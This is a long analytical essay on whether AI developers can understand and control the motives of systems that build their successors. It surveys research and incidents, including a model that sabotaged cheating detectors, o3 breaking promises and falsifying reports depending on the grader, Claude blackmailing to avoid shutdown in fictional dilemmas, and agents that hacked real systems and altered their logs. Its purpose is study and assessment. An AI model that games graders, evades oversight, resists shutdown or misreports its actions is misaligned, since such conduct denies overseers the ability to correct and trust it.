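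Developers have two main ways of training for good behaviour. In one, a grader, usually another AI, rewards the model for acting in line with written principles. Pachocki calls this very effective in the average case but brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covered. The other builds on pretraining, for example by adding texts that encourage good behaviour. But in later training, a model that has to reach very hard objectives can learn to distort its well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves them.

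No satisfactory theory predicts how a model will generalise, and Pachocki doubts that anyone can develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. OpenAI therefore relies heavily on checking its models, especially by monitoring their visible reasoning. It trains models on their results and tries not to train on the reasoning itself, so that they have no direct incentive to hide a bad aim there. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which training often has to supervise. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

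Pachocki describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a comparison can rank the two models, but it doesn't show what goals either would pursue in an untested situation.

### Shaping a successor on purpose

Whoever builds an AI system selects its training examples, sets its tasks, grades its answers and picks the version to keep. Under full automation, the current AI system would do all of this for its successor. If it had a motive that its developers didn't intend, it could pass that motive on through any of these choices. It could also do the safety work badly.

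In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic where such cheating was possible. As they expected, the model learned to make tests pass without solving the problem. It also began to cooperate with people who had harmful aims and to reason about harmful goals of its own, although the training had rewarded neither. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken the tool 12 percent of the time. The tools it produced were 65 percent as effective as a baseline.

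The setting was artificial, since the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks that allowed it. Weakening a detector also does not by itself give a successor a motive. But a developer would use tools like this one to decide whether a successor is acceptable, so an agent that damages them could let through a bad successor that it did not design.

Standard safety training on chat-style questions made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked much better. The model still cheated, but mostly didn't go on to the other misconduct. This weakens any claim that cheating must lead to sabotage. People found this remedy by noticing the failure and studying it, which shows what human involvement contributes.

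### Accidental transfer through generated data

A system can also pass on a tendency without aiming to, because models often learn from text that other models wrote. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the output so that only numbers remained, then trained a copy of the original model on it. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent before training.

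The researchers then used a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. This time they also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 percent of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1 percent for students of a normal teacher.

This can happen because the teacher and student have a common origin. Suppose both start with the same internal numbers, and the teacher's have since changed slightly. Let d be the list of those changes, and let J describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its numbers. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. In the simplest case, one small step of training to imitate the teacher moves the student in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this move and d is |Jd|², which cannot be negative. So whatever the text is about, the student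 never moves away from the teacher and usually moves closer.

The reasoning fails if the student began as a different model, because its outputs respond differently to changes. In the experiments, transfer between different models also mostly failed. A successor trained from scratch should therefore be much less exposed to this kind of transfer than a new version built on the same base model.

A developer might try to avoid this problem by having the student write all the text and using the older model only to grade it. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that traits can also pass through the grader's scores. The experiments used Llama and Qwen models, tasks such as writing numbers or syllables, and traits concerning pairs of animals. Measurements at the start of training were sometimes a poor guide to what followed. In one case, the initial estimate of how much of the trait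 the student would absorb was only 0.033, within a range that included zero, but the link between the scores and the trait strengthened during training. In four other pairs of runs, the link reversed partway through, from +0.26 to −0.38, but the trait still transferred.

A student model may end up with a different trait from its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examined teachers whose traits were closely related colours: red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion. Early in training, students shifted in broadly similar ways whatever their teacher's trait was. Later the related colours competed, and in some cases a neighbouring colour stayed ahead of the teacher's own.

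Nobody knows whether complicated motives can pass from a system to its successor the way a harmless trait like a favourite colour can. If they can, even a well-motivated system could give its successor a motive slightly different from its own. People who inspected the training data would see nothing wrong, because the motive wouldn't appear there in any form they could read.

### Selection during training

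Reinforcement learning can spread a trait that no teacher had and no grader rewarded. It is enough for the trait to turn up more often in attempts that score well. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form the equation is

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄.

Here z is the level of the trait in each attempt, w is the attempt's success, which determines how strongly training favours it, and w̄ is average success. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when attempts with more of the trait tend to succeed more.

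Suppose 40 percent of a model's attempts show some trait, such as a habit of guessing what the grader checks. Attempts with the trait succeed 60 percent of the time and the others 50 percent, so average success is 0.54 and the covariance between the trait and success is 0.024. If each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their success, the trait's share rises by 0.024/0.54, or about 4 percentage points, in the first round. Although nobody decided to reward the trait, its share reaches 80 percent after ten rounds and 96 percent after twenty.

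*Trait Hitchhiking* tested this pattern in a very simple simulated model with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. A hidden measure of quality determined the reward. The researchers kept the reward function the same and varied only how the trait was related to quality. Traits positively correlated with reward became more common, and negatively correlated traits became rarer.

The outcome also depends heavily on the starting point. In the invented example, a trait that starts at 1 percent instead of 40 reaches only 28 percent after twenty rounds. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which an already common tendency gets more chances to be strengthened. The work focuses on a model's state just before heavy reinforcement learning begins. If the builder is an AI, its choices at that stage could determine which of several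 tendencies later dominates.

Varied training may favour reward-seeking over more specialised habits. A habit that helps with one kind of task grows only when the model practises that kind of task, while trying to work out what the grader rewards can help with all of them. If a fixed amount of training is spread over 100 kinds of task, each specialised habit gets about a hundredth of the practice, but reward-seeking gets some from every task. *Physics of RL* explores this in a mathematical toy model, where reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is diverse enough. In the model, each tenfold drop in how common reward-seeking is at the start means that diversity must be multiplied by a roughly constant factor for reward-seeking to dominate.

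This hypothesis comes from a simplified model, and only experiments can show how strong the effect is. If it holds, a system whose only aim was to make its successor more capable would have a good reason to vary the training, and doing so would make reward-seeking more likely as a side effect.

### Whether faults fade or grow

A fault that passes to one successor need not pass to the next. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) explain what makes the difference with the example of two coding agents that both complete a task by working around a missing permission. One keeps no record of the method. The other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score and uses it again, and a later model learns the shortcut from the resulting work. Both agents made the same mistake, but the second agent's was passed on because it scored well and was saved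 for reuse.

A small risk of losing the intended motives at each succession becomes large over many successions. Suppose, for illustration, that each succession preserves the motives with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that 20 in a row all preserve them is 0.98^20, or about 0.67. Human correction would raise this figure, and deliberate corruption would lower it.

| Assumption | Chance that one succession keeps the motives | Chance that all 20 do |
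|---|---|---|
| No correction or corruption | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| People repair half of the failures before adoption | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| People repair nine in ten | 0.998 | 0.96 |
| No correction, and corruption spoils 3 more in every 100 | 0.95 | 0.36 |

A developer would need a failure rate of about one in 2,000 per succession to have a 99 percent chance of getting through all 20.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that each succession succeeds or fails independently. If there is instead a 98 percent chance that the method for passing on motives always works and a 2 percent chance that it always fails, the motives last through 20 successions with probability 0.98. The risk could also rise as the systems get harder to check. If the chance of failure starts at 2 percent per succession and doubles after every five successions, the probability that the motives last through all 20 is only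 about 0.20.

Anthropic describes a more gradual danger. The rare misbehavior of present models could compound as they build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood", until people lose control. Small differences in how each model shapes its successor would have a large effect over many generations. Suppose one action in 10,000 is seriously bad. After 20 successions, the rate would be nearly 2 percent if each model misbehaved 1.3 times as often as the last, but about one in 870,000 if each misbehaved 0.8 times as often.

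Anthropic also considers a good outcome possible, in which models might be aligned enough, and good enough at research, to find solutions that people have missed, or wise enough to halt development if they can't. But it thinks people may fail to build the tools needed to tell which outcome they are heading toward.

Nobody can yet estimate the factor by which misbehaviour would change. Gong and colleagues caution that existing experiments on misbehaving models don't necessarily show risk accumulating over rounds of self-improvement. Finding the same failure in several descendants doesn't prove they inherited it, since they might all have learned it from a common source. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is encouraging, but people directed that work, so it is little evidence of what would happen without them.

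A small flaw can also become more dangerous without becoming more common, if each successor inherits it unchanged but is more capable. Amodei argues that more capable agents with a similar level of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage in the summer's security incident involving OpenAI agents. He worries that such agents might exist within 6 to 12 months.

### Losing the chance to correct

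People have so far dealt with faults in AI systems by finding them and training the next model differently. Full automation removes this check by definition. A defender of automation might answer that people could let the process run, then examine the result and go back to an earlier version if they disliked it.

That answer requires people to notice the fault and be able to reverse its effects. The fault will be harder to notice if visible reasoning becomes a less reliable guide, as Pachocki expects. Its effects also become harder to reverse as it spreads. Gong and colleagues point out that removing the original source may not remove effects that later systems have already absorbed. If a developer found that a system three successions back had a bad motive, it might have to discard the three systems built since, along with the data and tools they produced. A competitor's lead or customers'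 dependence on the newest system would make that expensive.

The developer could also set up an automatic check in advance that stops the process whenever a successor fails. This would help as long as the check measured the right thing and the system couldn't alter it. But Gong and colleagues describe how the standard can drift. If a system revises the evaluator using results that the old evaluator selected, the new one may inherit and reinforce its blind spots, in which case successors would keep passing the check despite the flaws it misses.

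Understanding a system's motives also requires time. In criticising Anthropic's 14-day wait, Häggström assumes for argument's sake that six more generations would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous level of capability. On that assumption, the waiting periods add up to 12 weeks. People seem unlikely to work out the motives of six unfamiliar systems in that time unless the methods are in place before the process starts.

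### Would an AI build a successor that threatens it?

Unknown motives could be harmful even if they varied widely, because different goals can lead to the same intermediate aims. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that most goals give a capable system drives toward self-preservation, acquiring resources, protecting its goal and self-improvement, unless its designers take care to prevent them. For example, a system whose goal is to win at chess will win more games if it keeps running, has more computing power and plays better. It also has reason to keep that goal, because a version of itself without it would win fewer games.

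If this is right, people can predict some dangerous behaviour without knowing a system's final goal. A system driven to protect its goal would also have a reason to pass that goal on to its successor deliberately, even if its developers wanted the successor to have a different one.

Salib (2024), a law professor, accepts most of this reasoning in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* but argues that it gives an AI grounds to avoid self-improvement. People fear a more capable AI because its goals may conflict with theirs and they don't know how to align it. An AI considering building a more capable successor faces the same problem. Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a stronger AI to gather steel. The stronger AI soon starts taking apart the hardware that its maker runs on.

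Giving the successor the same goal doesn't necessarily help. If the goal counts only the paperclips that a system makes itself, a successor with the same goal would compete with the original for metal. Even if both systems are trained toward the same goal, the successor may learn a different one, because training only strengthens behaviour that correlates with the goal. Salib cites an AI trained to open chests with keys in a virtual world. Keys were scarce during training, so the AI learned to collect every key it found. When researchers later put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though half were useless.

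The first AI also can't easily copy the goals it actually learned into a successor, because they are spread across billions of numbers that it may not be able to interpret any better than people can. Exact copies avoid some of these problems, but they would again compete if each copy's goals referred to itself.

Salib then considers the order in which AI will acquire three abilities. Understanding the danger of a misaligned successor seems easiest, building a more capable successor is harder, and aligning it is hardest. If the abilities arrive in that order, an AI that can build a successor will already know the danger but not yet how to avoid it, so it will wait. Salib predicts that AI will plateau at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

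There is no sign of a plateau so far, and METR's assessment of Anthropic points to acceleration. This doesn't refute Salib, since people rather than the AIs are directing the work. But the argument gives little protection when a company orders an AI to build its successor, because an agent that mainly follows instructions will do so whatever it might have chosen for itself. Salib excludes this case by limiting the argument to systems that pursue their own goals, and calls the use of narrower, unaware AI to improve AI "a serious danger".

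Salib's argument rests on an AI wanting to preserve its goals, even if it doesn't care whether it survives. He allows that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a successor that shared its highest priorities. But the argument gives little protection if the AI doesn't care what its successor wants, and many possible motives would leave it indifferent. An agent that cares only about finishing its present task, or about the score it will get, loses nothing if its successor has different goals, so it would treat building one as just another task.

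An AI that learned how to pass on its own goals would have no reason to wait. Its readiness to go ahead wouldn't reassure people, because it might be confident that its successor will share its motives, which people can't identify. *on the adolescence of technology* adds that an AI that did pause full self-improvement would still improve in every way that didn't threaten it. It could overtake people in strategically important abilities without taking the step it feared.

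### From the premises to waiting

These premises support delaying full automation only if a mistake would probably do more harm than the delay. That is easier to accept if the mistake would be permanent and the delay would be useful. Amodei argues in the September essay that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He writes that present models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

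The developers draw somewhat different conclusions from much the same premises. Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". In a November essay, he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but said that halting AI development would be infeasible and undesirable. Pachocki wants automated research to concentrate on alignment, people to remain part of the process, and developers to slow down together where necessary. He writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Anthropic would welcome the option of a coordinated pause, on conditions that other developers would also have to meet.

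None of these developers has stopped automating AI research, which is less inconsistent than it may look. The argument for waiting concerns the step where people lose the power to refuse a successor. It gives no reason to stop using AI to write code or run experiments, as long as somebody can still find a fault and act on it. It does count against letting approval become a formality, because the developer would then lose the benefit of human correction while appearing to keep it.

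The length of the wait depends on whether people can learn to identify an AI's motives at all. If they can't, the argument supports a permanent ban. Amodei believes that safe AI is possible, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

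## Testing what AI agents are motivated by

People can understand an agent's motives to different degrees. Of the two software-repair agents described earlier, one aims for programs that work and the other for high marks from its grader. At a minimum, a developer would want to predict how each agent will behave in a new situation, such as when the tests miss a fault in its repair.

Ideally, developers would also explain how the agent's training produced the motive. If they knew which tasks or grading practices had made an agent seek high marks, they could look for the same conditions in other training runs and anticipate problems.

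Finding the motive inside the model is harder, because the developer would have to identify the internal computations that represent the grader and show that they drive the agent's choices. This evidence would be useful even if the agent behaved well whenever it suspected it was being tested.

The most demanding level is changing a motive reliably. The developer would have to turn the agent that seeks marks into one that serves users, and know that the change will hold in situations nobody has tested. An agent that builds its own successor could pass on any part of the old motive that remained.

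People don't have to reach these levels in order. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, and developers change a model's behaviour without being able to find what in the model causes it. But a fix that nobody understands is hard to trust in unfamiliar conditions, and fully automated RSI would create many of those.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

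The obvious way to test whether a model is trying to serve users or score well is to tell it that its grader and its users want different things, and see whom it obeys. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) that models can recognise this setup as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so its reward-seeking looked like loyalty to users.

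The researchers, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, instead changed what the model believed before the test began. They did this with invented documents, in four steps:

1. They described a fictional world in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. An AI model expanded each side's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers.
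2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, in the same way that pretraining teaches a model facts about the world.
3. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks, which mentioned neither preference, and counted how often each copy used each style.

The style choices were trivial, such as whether to put single or double quotation marks around text in a program. The choice does not affect how the program runs, so a model has no other strong reason to switch. The documents described only what people and graders preferred, not how an AI behaved, because the model might otherwise have copied the behaviour.

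An earlier version of the experiment failed because it changed the model's beliefs about only one party at a time. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law favoured a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. A model that serves users could likewise follow a grader's preference because it assumes that users share it. Teaching the model that users and the grader disagree rules out this explanation.

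The result is a difference between two rates. If R is the share of programs that use a certain style, then

gap = R(grader wants it, users don't) − R(users want it, grader doesn't).

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows users. It should be close to zero if the model cares about neither.

### One training run, early and late

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They compared four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and European law, a control that should matter little to a programmer. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three style choices and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

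Later versions sided more with the grader, whichever party it conflicted with. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, for example between users and the leadership, the gap changed comparatively little over the run. This helps check whether the later versions had merely become better at absorbing documents, since that should have made them more responsive to every party. The trend toward the grader was clear in only two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two.

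Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also ran a version about honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. In the test, the agent had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often the agent broke its promise.

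| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Percentages can understate such differences because a rate already near 0 or 100 has little room to change, so the researchers compared odds in the main analysis. When the model believed the grader wanted the task finished, the odds of a broken promise were about 68 times as high for the late version and about twice as high for the early version.

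Before it read any documents, the late version broke the promise at close to the 87 percent rate. But a copy kept the promise 91 percent of the time when it believed that the grader wanted honesty and its own developer's leadership did not. A tester who had seen only that copy would probably have thought well of it. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the agent could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

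### How far the result reaches

Before testing o3, the researchers checked the method on models whose motives they knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On the three other sets of tasks it mostly did, but the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think they had trained that copy less thoroughly, which is plausible because the original model already leaned toward the grader.

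A more independent check used two models from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, which had trained them on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original model, and 15 points in the one based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 in the original. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models seem to have learned a broader motivation to satisfy graders.

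The o3 result shows that reinforcement learning at a leading company can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks the grader rewards, but it doesn't show how common this is. The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one model family, on versions that had not had safety training, so it doesn't measure the products customers use. The low figure for the original Kimi suggests that models differ a lot, but the documents were about OpenAI's grader, which may have meant little to a model from another company. The tasks were also short, and an agent that spends weeks designing a successor might behave differently.

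If a new model showed no gap, it could mean that the model doesn't care about the grader or that the documents didn't work. The researchers had to revise their documents and training method many times before they got reliable results, and in complicated tasks the models sometimes failed to recall what they had learned. A more capable model might also notice that somebody had altered its beliefs. So for now the method is better at detecting reward-seeking than at ruling it out.

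Even when Højmark and colleagues' method finds a large gap, it cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect a different aim, for instance because bad marks would lead to retraining. Both do what the grader rewards while it has power over them. Under full automation, the AI would run the grader. The model that values approval might then adjust the grader to give higher marks, while the one with a hidden aim would no longer have a reason to seek its approval.

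### Explaining bad behaviour from training

In 2025, Anthropic reported a different failure, in which models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to explain this behavior and stop it.

The researchers considered three explanations. The training meant to make Claude behave well might have accidentally rewarded this behaviour. Training for other skills might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on patterns from pretraining. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of chat, while the dilemmas had the model act as an agent with tools. They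 thought the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go, with the AI turning on people.

Several results support this. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training it on fiction about admirable AIs improved its behaviour by changing what it expected of an AI, with the later stages of training left unchanged. The improvements also persisted through reinforcement learning, which would be surprising if that stage had caused the misbehaviour.

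This is a good explanation of one failure. When Anthropic added descriptions of tools to its chat-based safety training, misbehaviour in the dilemmas fell substantially, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. But Anthropic discovered the blackmail by testing for it and explained it only afterwards. It didn't predict the blackmail from the lack of tools in its training data.

This explanation also differs from the one that fits o3. Reinforcement learning made o3 more attentive to its grader, but it left the good effects of Claude's earlier training in place. The findings don't conflict, because the two models were trained and tested differently. They mean that nobody can assume more reinforcement learning always makes motives worse, or that it never does.

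### Training on actions and training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first tried to reduce misbehaviour by training Claude Sonnet 4 on situations very similar to the test. They generated thousands of dilemmas in which an unethical act would help the AI reach its goal, then trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the AI did not take the opportunity. Misbehaviour fell only from 22 percent to 15 percent.

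Next they changed the responses by prompting the model to reason openly about its ethics and values, then removed the prompt before training. The model still declined to misbehave in these examples, but it also gave good reasons. After training on them, its rate of misbehavior fell to about 3 percent.

In the best training data, it is the user who faces a dilemma, not the AI. The user has a reasonable goal that would be easier to reach by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and Claude gives thoughtful advice. In the table, tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads, and the rates are averages over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

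| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Behaving well in cases like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with reasons and more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising people on their dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. The last step in preparing it was for Claude to rewrite each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to act and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no additional training.

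The training methods also differed in how well they carried over to other situations. Training on cases like the test lowered the score on the test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky because the developer loses a warning sign while most of the problem remains. This happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas of this kind. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. The model trained on advice did best in the audits, although neither the audits nor the blackmail test resembled its training.

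Documents about the constitution, together with stories about good AIs, also cut the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent in one experiment, even though they had nothing to do with blackmail.

The experiments measured behaviour, so they don't establish that teaching reasons gives a model good motives. The "reasons" were explanations that the model wrote for a user, and the researchers had turned off its longer private reasoning in these datasets. The model might have absorbed the principles, or it might have learned more generally what Anthropic's graders and auditors like to see. Højmark and colleagues suspect that alignment training will increasingly have the second effect on models that already seek reward. Success in unfamiliar situations is evidence for the first possibility, as long as the model doesn't recognise them as tests. Anthropic partly addressed this worry by using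 models that predated its publication of the dilemmas, so the models could not have read about them.

### How well alignment training carries over

Seven months after these results, a researcher on the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings gave a less hopeful summary. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

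The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues report the methods that worked best on one problem, after trying many versions of the data, and they also describe training that failed to carry over. Lindsey describes how such efforts often turn out. A developer reading both would expect some training to carry over to new situations, but would have to test each case to find out. Kutasov and colleagues also say that several of their own results, good and bad, surprised them, which is another reason to test.

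Other work gives reason for hope about failures that people can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the failures, and the improvement held on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Each failure had a public benchmark for testing fixes, but no such benchmark exists for a hidden motive, which a developer might not even know is there.

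### Looking for a planted objective

An auditor who can only observe a model's behaviour will miss a hidden motive unless the behaviour reveals it. Reading the model's visible reasoning used to help, but it is becoming a less reliable guide, and Lindsey points to recent signs of this in models from Anthropic and OpenAI. So researchers also want to use interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations.

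To test whether an audit can uncover a model's motive, somebody has to know the motive already. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to have a motive they had chosen. They taught it about supposed flaws in the AI graders used in reinforcement learning, for example that graders rate recipes more highly if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. The resulting model had the strange but coherent aim of getting high scores from flawed graders, even when this made its answers worse for users.

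Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. These three could examine the model's internals and search its training data, and they also tried to provoke it into revealing the objective. The team that failed could only talk to the model.

This exercise is the clearest demonstration so far that auditors can identify a concealed motive, and a strong argument for giving outside auditors more than chat access. Anthropic has since used methods from the exercise in audits of real products. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model and published it so that other researchers can use it to compare auditing techniques.

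The exercise was easier than the real problem in some ways. The teams knew that the model had been through unusual training, and the objective came from documents that described the graders' supposed flaws in plain language, so anyone who searched the training data for the right words could find them. If a motive emerges because reinforcement learning happens to favour it, there may be no such documents. An auditor of a real model also doesn't know whether it has one hidden motive, several or none, so it is hard to know when to stop looking.

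### What researchers can see inside a model

A model's internal state is a long list of numbers that changes as the model processes each word. Interpretability researchers try to identify which patterns in these numbers correspond to which concepts. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal states into ordinary text, and has found what it describes as a mental workspace, holding thoughts that don't appear in the model's output.

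The Jacobian lens is a tool that measures how small changes in the numbers at a middle stage of a model's processing would alter what comes later. Researchers average these measurements over many passages to get a kind of dictionary for translating the middle stage into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the internal states into groups and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It detects the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

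Tools that show what a model represents do not directly show what motivates it. If the concept of a grader appears while a model is writing code, the model may be trying to please the grader, or it may have noticed that the task looks like a test and still be doing the work properly.

Højmark and colleagues summarise findings from Anthropic's own reports on its models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, although the prompts did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. For Claude Fable 5, researchers could use the model's internal activity to tell tasks that were easier to cheat on from harder ones, and the difference grew over training. When they suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it scored lower in training.

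The last step is an important intervention because suppressing the representation should have made no difference if the model wasn't using it. The result shows that representing the grader helped the model score well, as one would expect of a reward-seeker. But thinking about the grader would also help, to a lesser degree, an honest student who wants to know what the exam covers. To establish a motive, researchers would have to show that the same representation steers the model's choices in many situations, including those where pleasing the grader hurts the user.

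Two of the leading research groups have become less ambitious about explaining whole models. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team used to focus on a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more attention to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing its causes. Smith explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had already turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. These choices are sensible for people who have to deal with misbehaving models this year, but they make it less likely that anyone will soon be able to identify all of a model's motives.

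### Motives or badly specified tasks?

The public also got evidence from outside the laboratory in 2026, when agents in several incidents left their test environments and acted on real computer systems without authorisation. Many reports said the agents had "gone rogue". In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (2026), the technology writer Glyn Moody objects that the word treats software as human and obscures many of the important issues. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* advises journalists to avoid such language.

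The objection is partly about responsibility, since "rogue" suggests that an agent has turned against a blameless company. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that OpenAI's agents did things the company had not expected but apparently hadn't restricted them from doing. On this view, the incidents reveal badly specified tasks and poor safeguards, which let the agents earn rewards by succeeding in a way the company hadn't thought of.

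Those faults are real, but they don't rule out a motive. Suppose a builder promises to finish a job by Friday and breaks into a neighbour's shed to borrow tools. The contract didn't cover this, and a more careful client might have locked the gate. The client has still learned something about the builder, who must have known that nobody wanted a break-in. An agent that pursues success by any available method has a motive in the sense used here, and blocking one method won't remove it.

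Whether the agents knew that people would object is therefore important. According to Platformer, METR's investigation of the largest incident, involving OpenAI's agents, found only three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human to the hacking, cheating or other unwanted behaviour, and none did. Agents also tried to alter the records of what they had done. That is hard to explain if they thought the behaviour was permitted, although an agent might do it just because the altered record would score better.

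Other behaviour doesn't fit the simplest picture of reward-seeking, in which each agent seeks its own score. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, found that agents often pressed each other to risk failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, and that some agreed. They may have been pursuing the group's success, imitating the teamwork in the human writing they were trained on, or following requests, as agents routinely do. Each of these explanations implies different behaviour in other situations.

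Moody objects to human terms but concedes in the same Techdirt article that it is hard to see what other words would describe such operations. Goedecke (2026) goes further in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, arguing that treating agents as human-like is the better way to predict them. This approach accounts for the self-sacrifice, the division of labour and the arguments between agents, while someone who thinks of agents as mere programs needs a new theory for each. It doesn't require any belief about feelings, just as people don't need one to say that Amazon wants something.

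This is a fair defence of the vocabulary, but comparing AI agents with people can also mislead. If hundreds of human employees were planning a break-in, we would expect somebody to tell the police, or at least the boss. Human terms are useful for coming up with guesses, which people then have to test.

An incident is a poor test by itself because it shows only what agents did under one set of conditions. Højmark and colleagues learned about o3 by comparing two copies that differed only in what they believed about the grader. To learn as much from an incident, a developer would have to recreate it safely and change one thing at a time, such as explicitly forbidding outside access, removing the score, or leaving out the other agents' requests. If a clear prohibition stopped the behaviour even when the agents thought nobody was watching, bad instructions would explain most of what happened.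 If the agents ignored the prohibition whenever they expected to get away with it, they would have a motive that better instructions couldn't fix.

Interpretability can also help. Lindsey writes that investigations of this kind often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which features of the situation drove its decisions, and that the team has recently put a lot of work into them.

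Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* takes a middle position that fits the evidence. It describes the misbehaviour of current models as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like the product of a family of motives centred on doing well in training and tests. The o3 experiment supports this, as does the largest incident, in which the agents were trying to cheat on a benchmark. There is much less evidence that they were hostile to people or wanted power for its own sake. This is only mildly reassuring, because agents that cared only about their results still attacked real systems to get them.

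### Grading the four levels

An A means a developer could rely on the knowledge when leaving an agent unsupervised, and an F means the knowledge is no better than a guess. The grades are judgements about the evidence above, and another reader might set any of them one step higher or lower.

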